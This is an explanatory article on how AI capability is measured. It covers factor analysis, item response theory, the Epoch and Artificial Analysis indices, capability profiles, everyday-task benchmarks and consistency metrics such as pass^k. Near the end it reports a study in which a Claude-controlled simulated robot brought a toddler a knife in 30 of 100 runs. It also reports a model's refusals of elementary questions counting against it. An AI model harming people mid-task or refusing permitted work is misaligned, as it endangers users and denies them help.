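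Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores on the five core benchmarks and correlated what was left. The average correlation was −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as a sign that the general factor hides specialised groups of abilities, but the arithmetic alone would give about −0.25. All five benchmarks contributed almost equally to the first component, so each model's five leftover scores must nearly cancel out. The correlations between individual pairs of benchmarks are more informative. Leftover scores in contest mathematics and graduate-level science correlated +0.59, while those in grade-school mathematics and graduate-level science correlated −0.80. Among these models, those that did better in grade-school mathematics than the first component predicted tended to do worse than predicted in graduate-level science.

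A general factor, like a stable ranking, cannot justify comparing models to educational levels, because correlations don't depend on how high the scores are. If every model scored 30 points lower at counting objects in pictures, and no score hit zero, the correlation between counting and physics scores would be the same. A model with doctoral-level physics scores might still count much worse than a physicist.

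### Item response theory

Comparing models by their total number of right answers has an obvious drawback when they have taken different tests. Forty right answers on a hard test may reflect more ability than ninety on an easy one. Item response theory is a statistical model that deals with this by estimating test-takers' ability and items' difficulty on one scale. Its most common form is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

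where P(correct) is the probability of a right answer and exp is the exponential function. The test-taker's ability is θ (theta). The item's difficulty is b, the ability at which the chance of success is exactly one half. The item's discrimination is a, which sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. An item with a high a separates test-takers just below b from those just above it.

A model with ability θ = 2 has about an 82% chance of correctly answering an item with difficulty b = 1 and discrimination a = 1.5, because a(θ − b) = 1.5, exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, and the probability is 1/1.22. On a harder item with b = 3 and the same discrimination, the probability drops to about 18%. If that item has four options, the model might also guess correctly. Kearns gives a version of the formula with a guessing probability c, in which the chance of success is c + (1 − c)P, where P is the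 probability without guessing. With c = 0.25, the chance on the harder item is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.18, or about 39%.

A program estimates the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable. The estimates depend on each other, because an item counts as hard if able test-takers miss it, and a test-taker counts as able for getting hard items right. Enough overlapping results still determine the values relative to one another. The zero point is arbitrary because the formula uses only the difference θ − b, so adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged.

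The formula also makes the strong assumption that each item has the same difficulty for every test-taker. If some items are hard for one kind of test-taker and easy for another, a single θ will mispredict how both kinds perform.

### Two ways to build an index

The research organisation Epoch AI uses this approach to combine whole benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single value for general capability and fits a separate S-shaped curve to each benchmark to convert that value into an expected score. Benchmarks replace individual items, and a benchmark's score replaces the probability of a right answer. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, the statistical model resembles those of item response theory and can compare AI models that have never been tested on the same benchmark.

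If an old model was tested on benchmarks 1 and 2, and a new model on benchmarks 2 and 3, their results on benchmark 2 show how far apart the models are. The old model's results also show how hard benchmark 1 is relative to benchmark 2, and the new model's results do the same for benchmark 3. A chain of such overlaps can span many years, even though its first benchmarks saturated long ago. By June 2026 the index combined 41 benchmarks in this way. Epoch AI requires at least four results for each model and sets the scale, which has no maximum, by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

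Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174 on the index, five points above GPT-6 Astra. That gap is substantial, because when the index launched, a five-point gain went along with roughly a doubling of the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human.

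Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes an Intelligence Index that is a weighted average of benchmark scores. The index is w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where s₁ to sₙ are the scores and w₁ to wₙ are weights that add up to 1. The calculation is easy to follow and doesn't depend on a theory of how ability produces scores. But the people who build the index choose the weights, and an average can compare models fairly only if they have all been tested on the same benchmarks.

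The two methods also weight gains differently. A rise from 50% to 55% on one benchmark adds as much to an average as a rise from 90% to 95%. Under the item response formula, the first gain requires ability to rise by 0.20/a and the second by 0.75/a, nearly four times as much, because the curve flattens near the top.

Claude Fable 5.2 also led the Intelligence Index in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The new GPT-6.2 Astra came second, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. The Intelligence Index and the ECI use different scales, so a 60 on the Index cannot be compared with a 174 on the ECI.

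The indices put the same model first but can rank other models differently. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 as tied. In November, Epoch AI calculated a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra was the more capable of the two, according to Bogaart and colleagues. That probability accounts for uncertainty within Epoch AI's statistical model and set of benchmarks, but not for the possibility that a different, equally reasonable set of benchmarks would have given a different answer.

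Results for separate subjects help explain such disagreements. Epoch AI also calculates versions of its index for mathematics and software engineering, on the same scale as the general one. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives slightly earlier values for the same two models:

| Model | General | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
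| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra was ahead overall but behind in software, so a company that used the general index to choose a programming assistant would have picked the model that was worse at programming. The ranking of the later models also depended on the test. Claude Fable 5.2 had the higher Intelligence Index, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 to Claude's 75 on a test that Artificial Analysis built to measure how well language models plan and act in the physical world.

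### What an index value means

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes that any measure of AI capability can have this property. The essay compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The spacing comes from the choice of statistical model. If we stretched the upper part of the ECI scale and redrew each benchmark's curve to match, the gaps between models would change, but their order and every prediction would stay the same. The objection is therefore stronger against claims about the pace of progress, such as that it has sped up, than against rankings.

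A more serious problem arises when people are placed on the same scale as models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tried this and concluded that a single scale of difficulty does not work, because some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI. If a benchmark is rated as hard because models do badly on it, people who find it easy appear to have extremely high ability, which their results on other benchmarks contradict. The analysis therefore gave each test-taker four ability scores, so that a strong result on one kind of task no longer implies strong results on all the others.

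Epoch AI warns that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks, and that a specialised model may get a low value despite being very capable in its field. A model with a record value may still not be good enough for a given job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and all six fell short of the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI. The index is best suited to tracking broad progress as individual benchmarks come into and go out of use, which is what Epoch AI built it for.

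### Separating size, ability and error

Kearns thought that existing methods confused ability with size. Factor analysis allows for errors specific to each test but ignores how many parameters a model has. Another approach predicts scores from principal components, which leave no room for test-specific error, so a badly worded task can distort the estimate of ability. Kearns combined the strengths of both in a structured capabilities model, which has two steps:

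θ = w log n + u

y = Lθ + e

In the first line, a model's abilities θ (a list of five numbers) depend on its number of parameters n. The weights w give the effect of size on each ability, and u is how far the model is above or below the level expected for its size. In the second line, y is the model's task scores after a transformation that straightens the S-shaped curve, L contains the loadings, and e is the error specific to each task.

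An ordinary factor analysis of the 19 tasks produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first was strongest on simple tasks such as counting objects in a list, the second on tasks that need some intuition about meaning, such as recognising sarcasm, and the third on tasks that involve keeping track of several changes in a row. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion created by size, and that the "artificial general ability" of Ilić and Gignac probably was too.

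Kearns's own comparisons weaken this conclusion. A version with the transformed scores but without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). So the transformation seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size changed little.

In the stricter test, Kearns left out each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the models in the bottom 80% on the missing task to work out how scores on it depended on those abilities, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. This imitates the practical problem of forecasting how well stronger models will do on a new test.

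| Method | Average squared error on the top 20% |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

Kearns's model had a smaller error than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference between the averages was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of that difference came from a single task, which involved working out when something could have happened from a list of events. Both methods did far better than size alone, so results on known tasks help predict results on a new one beyond what size predicts, although all 19 tasks were multiple-choice and came from the same benchmark. It is harder to tell from these results whether a model does better with one ability or five.

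### The case for profiles

A profile keeps a separate score for each ability. The following numbers are invented, but they show what an average can hide.

| Ability | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 95 | 50 |
| Mathematics | 90 | 45 |
| Keeping track of changes | 45 | 95 |
| Visual perception | 50 | 90 |
| **Average** | **70** | **70** |

Both models average 70, but A is the better choice for questions about tax law and B for finding things in photographs of a warehouse. Their averages also overstate how well they do on tasks that need every ability. Suppose a task has four steps, one for each ability, and all of them must succeed. If the scores are percentage chances of success and the steps are independent, A and B each complete the task about 19% of the time, while a model scoring 70 on every ability would complete it 24% of the time.

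Designers of profiles must first decide which abilities to list. One way is to describe what each question demands. Lexin Zhou and colleagues introduced a method for this, called ADeLe, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation* (2025). *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. ADeLe has 18 scales for different demands, covering both thinking skills and knowledge, and a written rubric defines the levels of each scale from 0 to 5 and above. A strong language model reads the question and its marking rules, without seeing how any model answered, and assigns a level on every scale. A long logic puzzle might get a high level for quantitative and logical reasoning and a low one for attention and searching.

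When many questions have such labels, evaluators can build a model's profile by measuring how its success rate changes as each demand rises. They can then label a new question and use the profile to predict whether the model will answer it correctly. They can also use the labels to check what a benchmark tests. If most questions in a "reasoning" benchmark require a high level of knowledge, a model may score poorly because it lacks facts.

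The results of factor analysis and the ECI depend on which models are in the data, and Romero and colleagues point out that a population of models is a very unstable reference because it changes so fast. ADeLe has the advantage here because its rubric stays the same when new models arrive. ADeLe's weak point is the labelling, since a language model that misjudges what a question requires will introduce an error into every profile that uses the question. Romero and colleagues have also begun to tie the levels to the share of the world's population that could succeed at each one. In their first calibration, AI systems ranked higher relative to people in knowledge than in the other abilities, an unevenness that a single number would hide.

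Other profiles use lists of abilities from human psychology. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues score models on ten cognitive abilities drawn from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which Freiesleben also proposed as a first draft for AI. Krakauer summarises their definition of AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Because the definition requires versatility, an excellent result in mathematics cannot make up for a missing ability. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework for measuring progress towards AGI is also organised around cognitive abilities.

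Kearns opposes this use of human theories because models, unlike people, improve predictably as parameters are added, and test questions are more likely to leak into a model's training than into a person's education. Kearns would instead derive the list of abilities from models' results. The failure of Ilić and Gignac's four-ability model gives this view some support, though the fault may lie in their tests. They sorted existing benchmarks into categories of human ability, and a history quiz that requires close reading could fit two of those categories.

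The choice between the two approaches depends on what the profile is for. Abilities found in models' own results may well be better for predicting how a model will do on a new task, even if they have no counterpart in people. But a profile meant to show whether a model can do what a well-educated adult can has to include the abilities such adults have, whether or not these form separate factors in models. For example, keeping track of a changing situation matters to someone who relies on an assistant, even if that ability correlates almost perfectly with mathematical ability across all current models.

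Profiles are less convenient than a single number. Each score needs its own evidence of validity and enough questions to be precise, and a buyer still has to reach one decision. But a profile lets the buyer choose how much weight to give each ability. In the invented example, an adviser who weights knowledge at 0.5, mathematics at 0.3 and the other two abilities at 0.1 each would rate model A at 84 and model B at 57.

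## What counts as an everyday task and how to test it

A tax adviser can base the weights in a profile on the job, but anyone who claims that a model handles everyday tasks well needs a list of those tasks and some idea of how often each comes up. There are at least three ways to draw up that list, and they produce different lists.

An everyday task usually means one that most adults can do without specialist training, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture, an example from Google DeepMind's benchmark of elementary tasks. The term could also mean tasks that adults often need to do, whether or not they do them well, or whatever people ask AI systems to do. The answers in this table are rough guesses for adults in a rich country.

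| Task | Can most adults do it? | Do adults often need to do it? | Do people often ask a chatbot to do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording an awkward email | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loading a dishwasher | Yes | Yes | No |
| Naming the colour of one letter in a neon sign | Yes | No | No |
| Working out which of two loans costs less | Many can't | Sometimes | Yes |
| Fixing a bug in a program | No | No | Yes |

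A test made only of tasks that nearly everyone can do would leave out comparing loans, which people need to do even if they can't work with percentages. Those people have the most to gain from a good assistant.

The list also needs weights that reflect how often each task comes up. For example, a model that rewords emails well 99% of the time and reads clocks correctly 40% of the time scores 69.5% if the two tasks count equally, but 96% if they are weighted for a user who rewords emails 95% of the time and reads clocks 5% of the time.

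### Finding out what most adults can do

To show that most adults can do a task, researchers have to test it on adults, preferably a random sample. They also need a threshold, such as 90% of people succeeding, and a sample large enough to tell whether the task meets it. Nine people are too few even if they all succeed, because that would still happen about 5% of the time if only 72% of adults could do the task (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a true rate below 90% with the same confidence takes at least 29 people, all of whom must succeed.

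The best sample of people for this purpose comes from the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. The survey tests how well adults read and use numbers, and its latest round, in 2022 and 2023, also tested adaptive problem solving. According to Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, that round covered 160,000 adults in 31 countries, representing 673 million people aged 16 to 65.

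The OECD has used the survey's questions to assess AI twice, in 2016 and 2021. For the 2021 assessment, it asked experts whether computers could solve the questions, rather than running a model on them. According to the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?*, the experts' 2021 judgements implied that AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy and between 57% and 88% in numeracy. The experts thought that AI's literacy had improved considerably since 2016, and they expected AI to solve both tests completely by 2026.

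That year has now come. The forecast looks plausible for the written questions, given the mathematics that frontier models do, but it is based on experts' judgement of what computers could do rather than on test results. Checking it would mean giving the questions to current models and comparing their results with those of adults in the newer survey, which took place after the experts gave their opinions.

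The OECD also took a random sample of people, not of tasks. Specialists wrote the questions to cover literacy and numeracy at different levels of difficulty, and many adults get the harder ones wrong. So the survey can show where a model would rank among adults in reading and arithmetic, but not what share it could do of the things most adults can do. Nobody has a full list of those things to sample from.

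### Finding out what people need and what they ask for

Tasks that adults often need to do are easier to sample, at least in principle. Researchers could draw them from diaries that a random selection of people keep on randomly chosen days. Rare but important tasks, such as filing a tax return, would hardly appear unless the researchers deliberately drew more of them.

A robotics benchmark called BEHAVIOR-1K comes close to this method. Its designers surveyed people about which household tasks they wanted robots to help with, and built 1,000 simulated activities from the answers, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Wanting help with a task is not quite the same as needing to do it, since someone who cooks every day and enjoys it may not want a robot's help. In a 2025 competition, the best team fully completed 12.4% of the tasks. On RLBench, a set of 18 short manipulation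 tasks in a controlled simulation, the best method succeeded 89.4% of the time. The two benchmarks differ in task length and setting as well as in where the tasks came from, but a reader who saw only the RLBench figure would greatly overestimate how close robots were to doing household chores.

Companies have records of what people ask AI to do. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used an automated system designed to protect users' privacy to classify a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations up to July 2025. By then, around 10% of the world's adults had adopted the chatbot. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing were the most common topics and together made up nearly 80% of conversations. Programming made up a fairly small share.

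OpenAI's economists worked on the study with David Deming of Harvard. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts the sample at 1.5 million conversations, all from consumer plans, so it leaves out employees who use a company account. It also leaves out anything people stopped asking after they tried it once and got a useless answer, which means a model's weaknesses can disappear from the records without anyone fixing them.

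A random sample of conversations gives more weight to people who use AI more. To describe a typical user, researchers would have to sample people first and then take the same number of conversations from each.

Usage records also go out of date. In 2026 OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra as a system that could operate a computer to search for a paediatrician, look for an apartment and book an appointment at the motor vehicle office. A sample that ends in July 2025 can't show how often people now ask for errands like these.

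Turning a conversation into a test item is harder than finding it, because most requests for advice have no answer key. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, describes asking Claude for ways to build a community for paying newsletter subscribers. Claude suggested a permanent chat channel and called it low maintenance. Illingworth decided that it would need hundreds of active members and a good deal of the owner's time, and Claude had asked about neither. A grader could not mark this suggestion down, as they could a wrong sum, without knowing how many hours Illingworth had to spare.

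### Written tests, from HellaSwag to SimpleBench

Most tests of everyday ability use questions that researchers wrote themselves, partly because these are easy to mark. In HellaSwag, from 2019, a model reads the start of an ordinary scene and picks the most plausible of four continuations. WinoGrande, from the same year, tests whether a model can work out what a word refers to. In "The vase would not fit in the box because it was too wide", "it" is the vase, but changing "wide" to "narrow" makes "it" the box. At launch, people scored above 90% on both tests and models did much worse. Frontier models caught up within a few years, and both tests are now mainly of historical interest.

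GAIA tests the work of an assistant rather than common sense. Its questions often take several steps to answer, such as searching the web, opening a file and combining what the two contain. Stanford HAI reports that the best accuracy rose from about 20% in January 2025 to 74.5% that September, compared with 92% for people. Several generations of models have appeared since. People can answer most of the questions, but GAIA's designers chose them based on their own idea of what an assistant should be able to answer, with no record of actual requests to support the choice.

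SimpleBench returned to questions that need no research. It covers space and time, social situations and trick questions. A similar question would be: "Ana drops three coins into a paper cup, turns the cup upside down on the kitchen table, then carries the cup to the bedroom. Where are the coins?" They are still on the kitchen table. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the benchmark has 213 questions with six options each, so random guessing would score about 17%, and evaluators average five runs of each model. The standard instructions tell the model that it is an expert who always picks "the most realistic answer", which is a useful hint for trick questions.

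Scores on SimpleBench rose quickly, from 41.7% for OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024 to 76.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, which ranked first in November 2025. The human baseline stayed at 83.7%. The team later added a score of 81.9% for Claude Fable, but has since crossed out both that score and the statement that people outperform every tested model. The words "Still Surpasses" are also crossed out in the website's subtitle, which described human reasoning as ahead of frontier models. This probably means that a newer model has passed 83.7%.

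The SimpleBench human baseline comes from nine people, who answered only some of the questions, according to Epoch AI. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which is a guess, the standard error of the nine-person average is 10/√9, or 3.3 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 91%. This interval also assumes that the nine people were selected at random. An early version of the site, *Simple Bench*, put English-speaking humans, including "smart highschoolers", at 90% or more, so the team's estimate has since fallen by over six points.

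This rough baseline was enough to show that people beat o1-preview, which trailed by 42 points, but not that they beat Claude Fable, which trailed by 1.8. It also would not have been enough to show that a model scoring 86% reasons about everyday situations better than most people. The team was right to withdraw its claim, but claiming that models do better than people would require testing far more than nine people.

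### Reading an analogue clock

Models have taken longer to catch up on reading clocks. Alek Safar launched ClockBench in September 2025 with 180 clock faces and four questions on each. Illingworth reports that five people read the clocks correctly 89.1% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the best of eleven models. When they were wrong, people were typically out by three minutes and the best model by an hour.

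A mistake of that size suggests that a model confused the hands rather than read them imprecisely. Stanford HAI describes a study in which Fu and colleagues trained models on 5,000 artificial pictures of clocks. The models got better at familiar clock styles but not at real photographs or at dials with distorted shapes and thinner hands. When a model mixed up the hour and minute hands, it also became worse at judging which way the hands pointed.

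The best score has nonetheless risen fivefold in a year. On an intermediate leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, a model from Alibaba led with 39.4%. GPT-5.4 had reached 50.6% by March 2026, according to the *AI Index* (the chapter's opening summary gives 50.1%). In September 2026 Illingworth reported 66.7% for the top model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 90.7% for people.

People were therefore still 24 points ahead in September. Five people are enough to support this comparison, because the model's sampling error on 180 clocks is about seven points either way, and having picked five unusually good clock-readers could hardly explain the rest of the gap. But GPT-5.6 Sol belongs to the generation before GPT-6, so the best models can probably now score higher than 66.7%.

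Safar kept the full question set private, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, so leaked answers probably don't explain the rise. But developers may have trained models on their own clock images once the weakness became well known. Illingworth thinks the benchmark itself made the gap close, because clock faces have right answers and anyone can produce as many labelled examples as they like. The score may therefore have risen faster than models' ability to read gauges, maps and other pictures that nobody has turned into a benchmark.

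### Errands on a computer and chores at home

Tests of computer use check whether a model can complete tasks. OSWorld has 369 tasks that involve desktop programs, websites and files. Computer science students solve about 72% of them, usually in around two minutes each. Early models solved at most 12%, and Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 66.3%, according to Stanford HAI's review. The students are a demanding comparison group for everyday tasks, because many adults would get stuck on tasks that these students finish in two minutes.

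A newer version, OSWorld 2.0, has replaced it in product launches. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. These scores can't be compared with the students' 72%, which is from the original version.

Live websites may be harder than prepared ones. On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks in a realistic but controlled web environment, models reached 74.3% by early 2026, close to the human score of 78.2%. ClawBench tests models on everyday errands on real websites. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported its headline result as 33% in *33%！Claude、GPT、Gemini 在真实网站上集体翻车，ClawBench 把 AI agent 打回原形* (2 September 2026). The two benchmarks also use different tasks, so the gap between 74% and 33% can't be attributed to live websites alone. Stronger models have come out since.

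Chatbots can't do physical chores such as loading a dishwasher, but the language models behind them can now control robots. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) tested how well language models could control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model got five practice attempts at each task and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then made ten scored attempts in new rooms with different lighting and layouts.

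GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 61 successes in 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Thirty of its successes came from three tasks it never failed: playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor. All the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and they put no laundry in the washing machine.

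The 61% figure therefore depends heavily on which ten tasks the designers picked. One task was using an abacus, which few people need to do at home. If the designers had weighted the tasks by how often people do them at home, dishes and laundry would have counted for much more and the score would have been far lower.

### Representative tasks and tasks that models fail

A representative sample of everyday tasks gives an unbiased estimate of how often a model succeeds, but models soon score close to 100%, which makes them hard to tell apart. Suppose one model succeeds at 98% of everyday tasks and another at 99%. The second fails half as often, which its users would notice. On a test of 200 tasks, we would expect four failures from the first model and two from the second, and chance could easily reverse their order. Each model would have to attempt about 1,100 tasks just for the difference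 of one percentage point to equal its 95% margin of error.

Choosing tasks that models fail keeps a test informative for longer. HellaSwag used a program to generate wrong endings and kept the ones that fooled the models of the day, while checking that people could still spot them. SimpleBench and ClockBench also target known weaknesses. A score of 50% on such a test doesn't mean that the model fails half of all everyday tasks, because the designers could have obtained 30% or 70% by changing the mix of tasks.

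Choosing test tasks because a model failed them can make the model appear to improve when it hasn't. If a model has a 90% chance of success on each of 1,000 tasks, it will fail about 100 of them in one run. Its score on those 100 tasks is zero in that run, but the same model would score about 90% on them in a second run. Choosing only tasks the model fails on several attempts reduces this effect.

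Picking tasks by intuition carries a different risk, which is that the designer may misjudge what a task requires. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of household challenges says he had expected putting a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, did both with cameras alone, after operators had guided the robot through the task hundreds of times. This result shows that a robot can learn the task, but not that it could do another chore without training.

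Tests of this kind are still the right way to find out what can go wrong. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well when they answered in text, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot. With Claude Haiku 5.5 in control, the robot brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures and warn that the results don't reflect real-world rates. Even so, the results show that good answers in text are poor evidence of safe behaviour in a kitchen.

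Designers can get some of the benefits of both kinds of sample if they record how they selected the tasks. Suppose they start with a representative pool of 10,000 tasks, and an older model fails 200 of them. They keep 100 of the failures, which is one in two, and 98 of the 9,800 successes, which is one in a hundred. A newer model then fails 20 of the tasks that the older model failed and one of the tasks that it solved. The raw failure rate is 21 out of 198, or 10.6%. But each of the 20 failures represents two tasks in the pool, and the other failure represents 100, so the estimate for the whole pool is 20 × 2 + 1 × 100 = 140 failures, or 1.4%. This estimate is imprecise because 100 of the 140 failures come from one task. Keeping more of the tasks that the older model solved would make it more precise, but the test would take longer.

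## Getting easy questions right every time

A model that fails 1.4% of everyday tasks might fail the same few tasks every time, or it might have a 1.4% chance of failing any task on any attempt. A score based on one attempt per task doesn't show which is true. In the first case, users can learn which tasks not to give it. In the second, it could fail any task, but asking again usually fixes the mistake.

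Ability and consistency are therefore different things. A model has shown some ability at a task once it succeeds other than by luck. Its consistency is how often it gets every repeat or close variant of the task right.

### One success or all of them

Suppose a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, and each attempt is independent of the others. Researchers use three measures of success:

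pass@1 = p

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Pass@1, written here as p, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If p is 0.97, at least one of four attempts is almost certain to succeed. The chance that all four succeed is 0.97⁴, or 0.89, and the chance that all sixteen of sixteen attempts succeed is 0.97¹⁶, or 0.61.

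Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers run the model n times, count the c correct answers and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Suppose a model gets a question right in five runs out of six. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six runs, and only 5 of them leave out the wrong answer, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%, while pass@4 is 100%.

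A benchmark averages these values over all its questions, and the average pass^k depends on how the errors are spread. A model with a 97% chance on every question has an average pass^4 of 89%. A model that always gets 97 questions out of 100 right and always misses the other three has the same pass@1, but its pass^4 and pass@4 are both 97%, because trying again never changes the result. The gap between pass@k and pass^k therefore shows how much of a model's failure is due to chance.

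### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark of elementary tasks, on 24 November 2026. It tests models on both repeats and variants. Its 544 questions, 316 of which include an image, cover 20 narrow skills, such as counting objects, reading text in a picture, following an arrow, sorting a list and tracking something as it moves.

The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question, or seed, and three variants that should need the same skill and be equally difficult. One seed shows coloured text and asks for the colour of the second letter in every word. Its variants use other pictures and ask about the third letter of each word, every vowel, or the second consonant of each word. (The last of these looks slightly harder, since the model also has to skip the vowels.)

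Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on every question, without web search, code or other tools. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, marked the answers. In a later check, Claude Fable 5.2 judged that only about 3% of the answers marked wrong might have been correct or defensible.

The main score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it attempts each of the four questions in a family four times. The researchers estimate it by calculating pass^4 for each question from its six runs and multiplying the four results.

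Some press coverage got this wrong. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) described an exam that asks the same question many times, and mentioned neither the variants nor the images. It also said that the best model still fails about "one in thirteen easy questions". That is the share of families that GPT-6.2 Astra failed, and one wrong answer in 16 is enough to fail a family. Its pass^4 on individual questions was 97.5%, so it failed about one in forty. Rojas had described the four variants correctly a week earlier, in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (2026).

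### How the errors cluster

The table below compares the five best models' family scores with two predictions. The first assumes that all 16 attempts are independent. The second uses each model's measured pass^4 on single questions and assumes only that failures on different questions in a family are independent.

| Model | One attempt | All 16 right, if every attempt is independent | All 16 right, if only the questions are independent | All 16 right, measured |
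|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 84% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 84% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 81% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |

All five models did far better than they would have if every attempt were independent, so their errors must cluster. They cluster mostly within single questions. A model that gets a question wrong tends to get it wrong again, but this is only a weak sign that it will fail the other three questions in the family. The measured family scores have margins of error of four to six percentage points, so the order of models ranked next to each other is uncertain.

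GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were the least random. Its pass@4 was 97.9% and its pass^4 was 97.5%, so it was right every time or wrong every time on almost every question. Rojas's December article opens with a sum that a chatbot usually gets right, but few of this model's mistakes were like that. GPT-6.2 Sol solved slightly more questions at least once (98.4%) but fewer every time (95.8%). These differences are within the margin of error, but they show how a model could solve more questions than another and still be less consistent. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family scores came from questions that a model missed in all six runs, and the rest came from questions with mixed results.

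Kelly and colleagues conclude that when frontier models fail elementary tasks, it is rarely because they lack the capability. Their evidence is that the top 12 models scored between 99.3% and 100% on family pass@4. This is a generous test, because one correct answer in 16 attempts, on any of a family's four questions, is enough to pass. A model that always solved three questions in each family and never solved the fourth would score 100%.

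Failures of roughly this kind were common. Each of the top 12 models made all its mistakes on a single question in 61% to 85% of the families where it made any. Models from different companies also tended to fail the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, and the other three questions wrong in 11 of 324. Bad luck can't explain this difference, so either the variant is harder in a way that the reviewers missed, or it exposes a weakness that the models share. A model that fails one variant every time lacks the ability to do the task in that form, even if it looks inconsistent to a user who sees it handle a request that seems nearly identical.

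Requiring 16 correct answers also magnifies small differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single attempt but by 29.4 points on whole families. Some of that gap came from refusals, which the researchers count as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in only 1.6% of attempts, but those refusals lowered its family score by 4.4 points.

### What more reasoning fixes

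The scores in the table come from high reasoning settings, and consistency depends heavily on the setting. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 was still 97.9%, but its pass^4 fell to 90.7% and its family score to 74.3%. For this model, extra reasoning mostly helped it consistently answer questions that it could already get right some of the time. People who use a faster setting get noticeably less consistent answers than the leaderboard shows.

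Higher effort helped mainly with questions about text and symbols. On mathematical and procedural tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon's family score rose from 55.1% at low effort to 97.5% at high effort. On visual tasks, it rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

Visual errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. Most of them came from misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) or from miscounting (23%). Claude Fable 5.2 sorted the answers by cause, and a second model's labels gave a visual share of 72%. These shares depend partly on how many visual questions the designers included. However, the top nine models' family scores also ranged from only 64% to 89% on questions with images, compared with 83% to 97% on questions with text alone.

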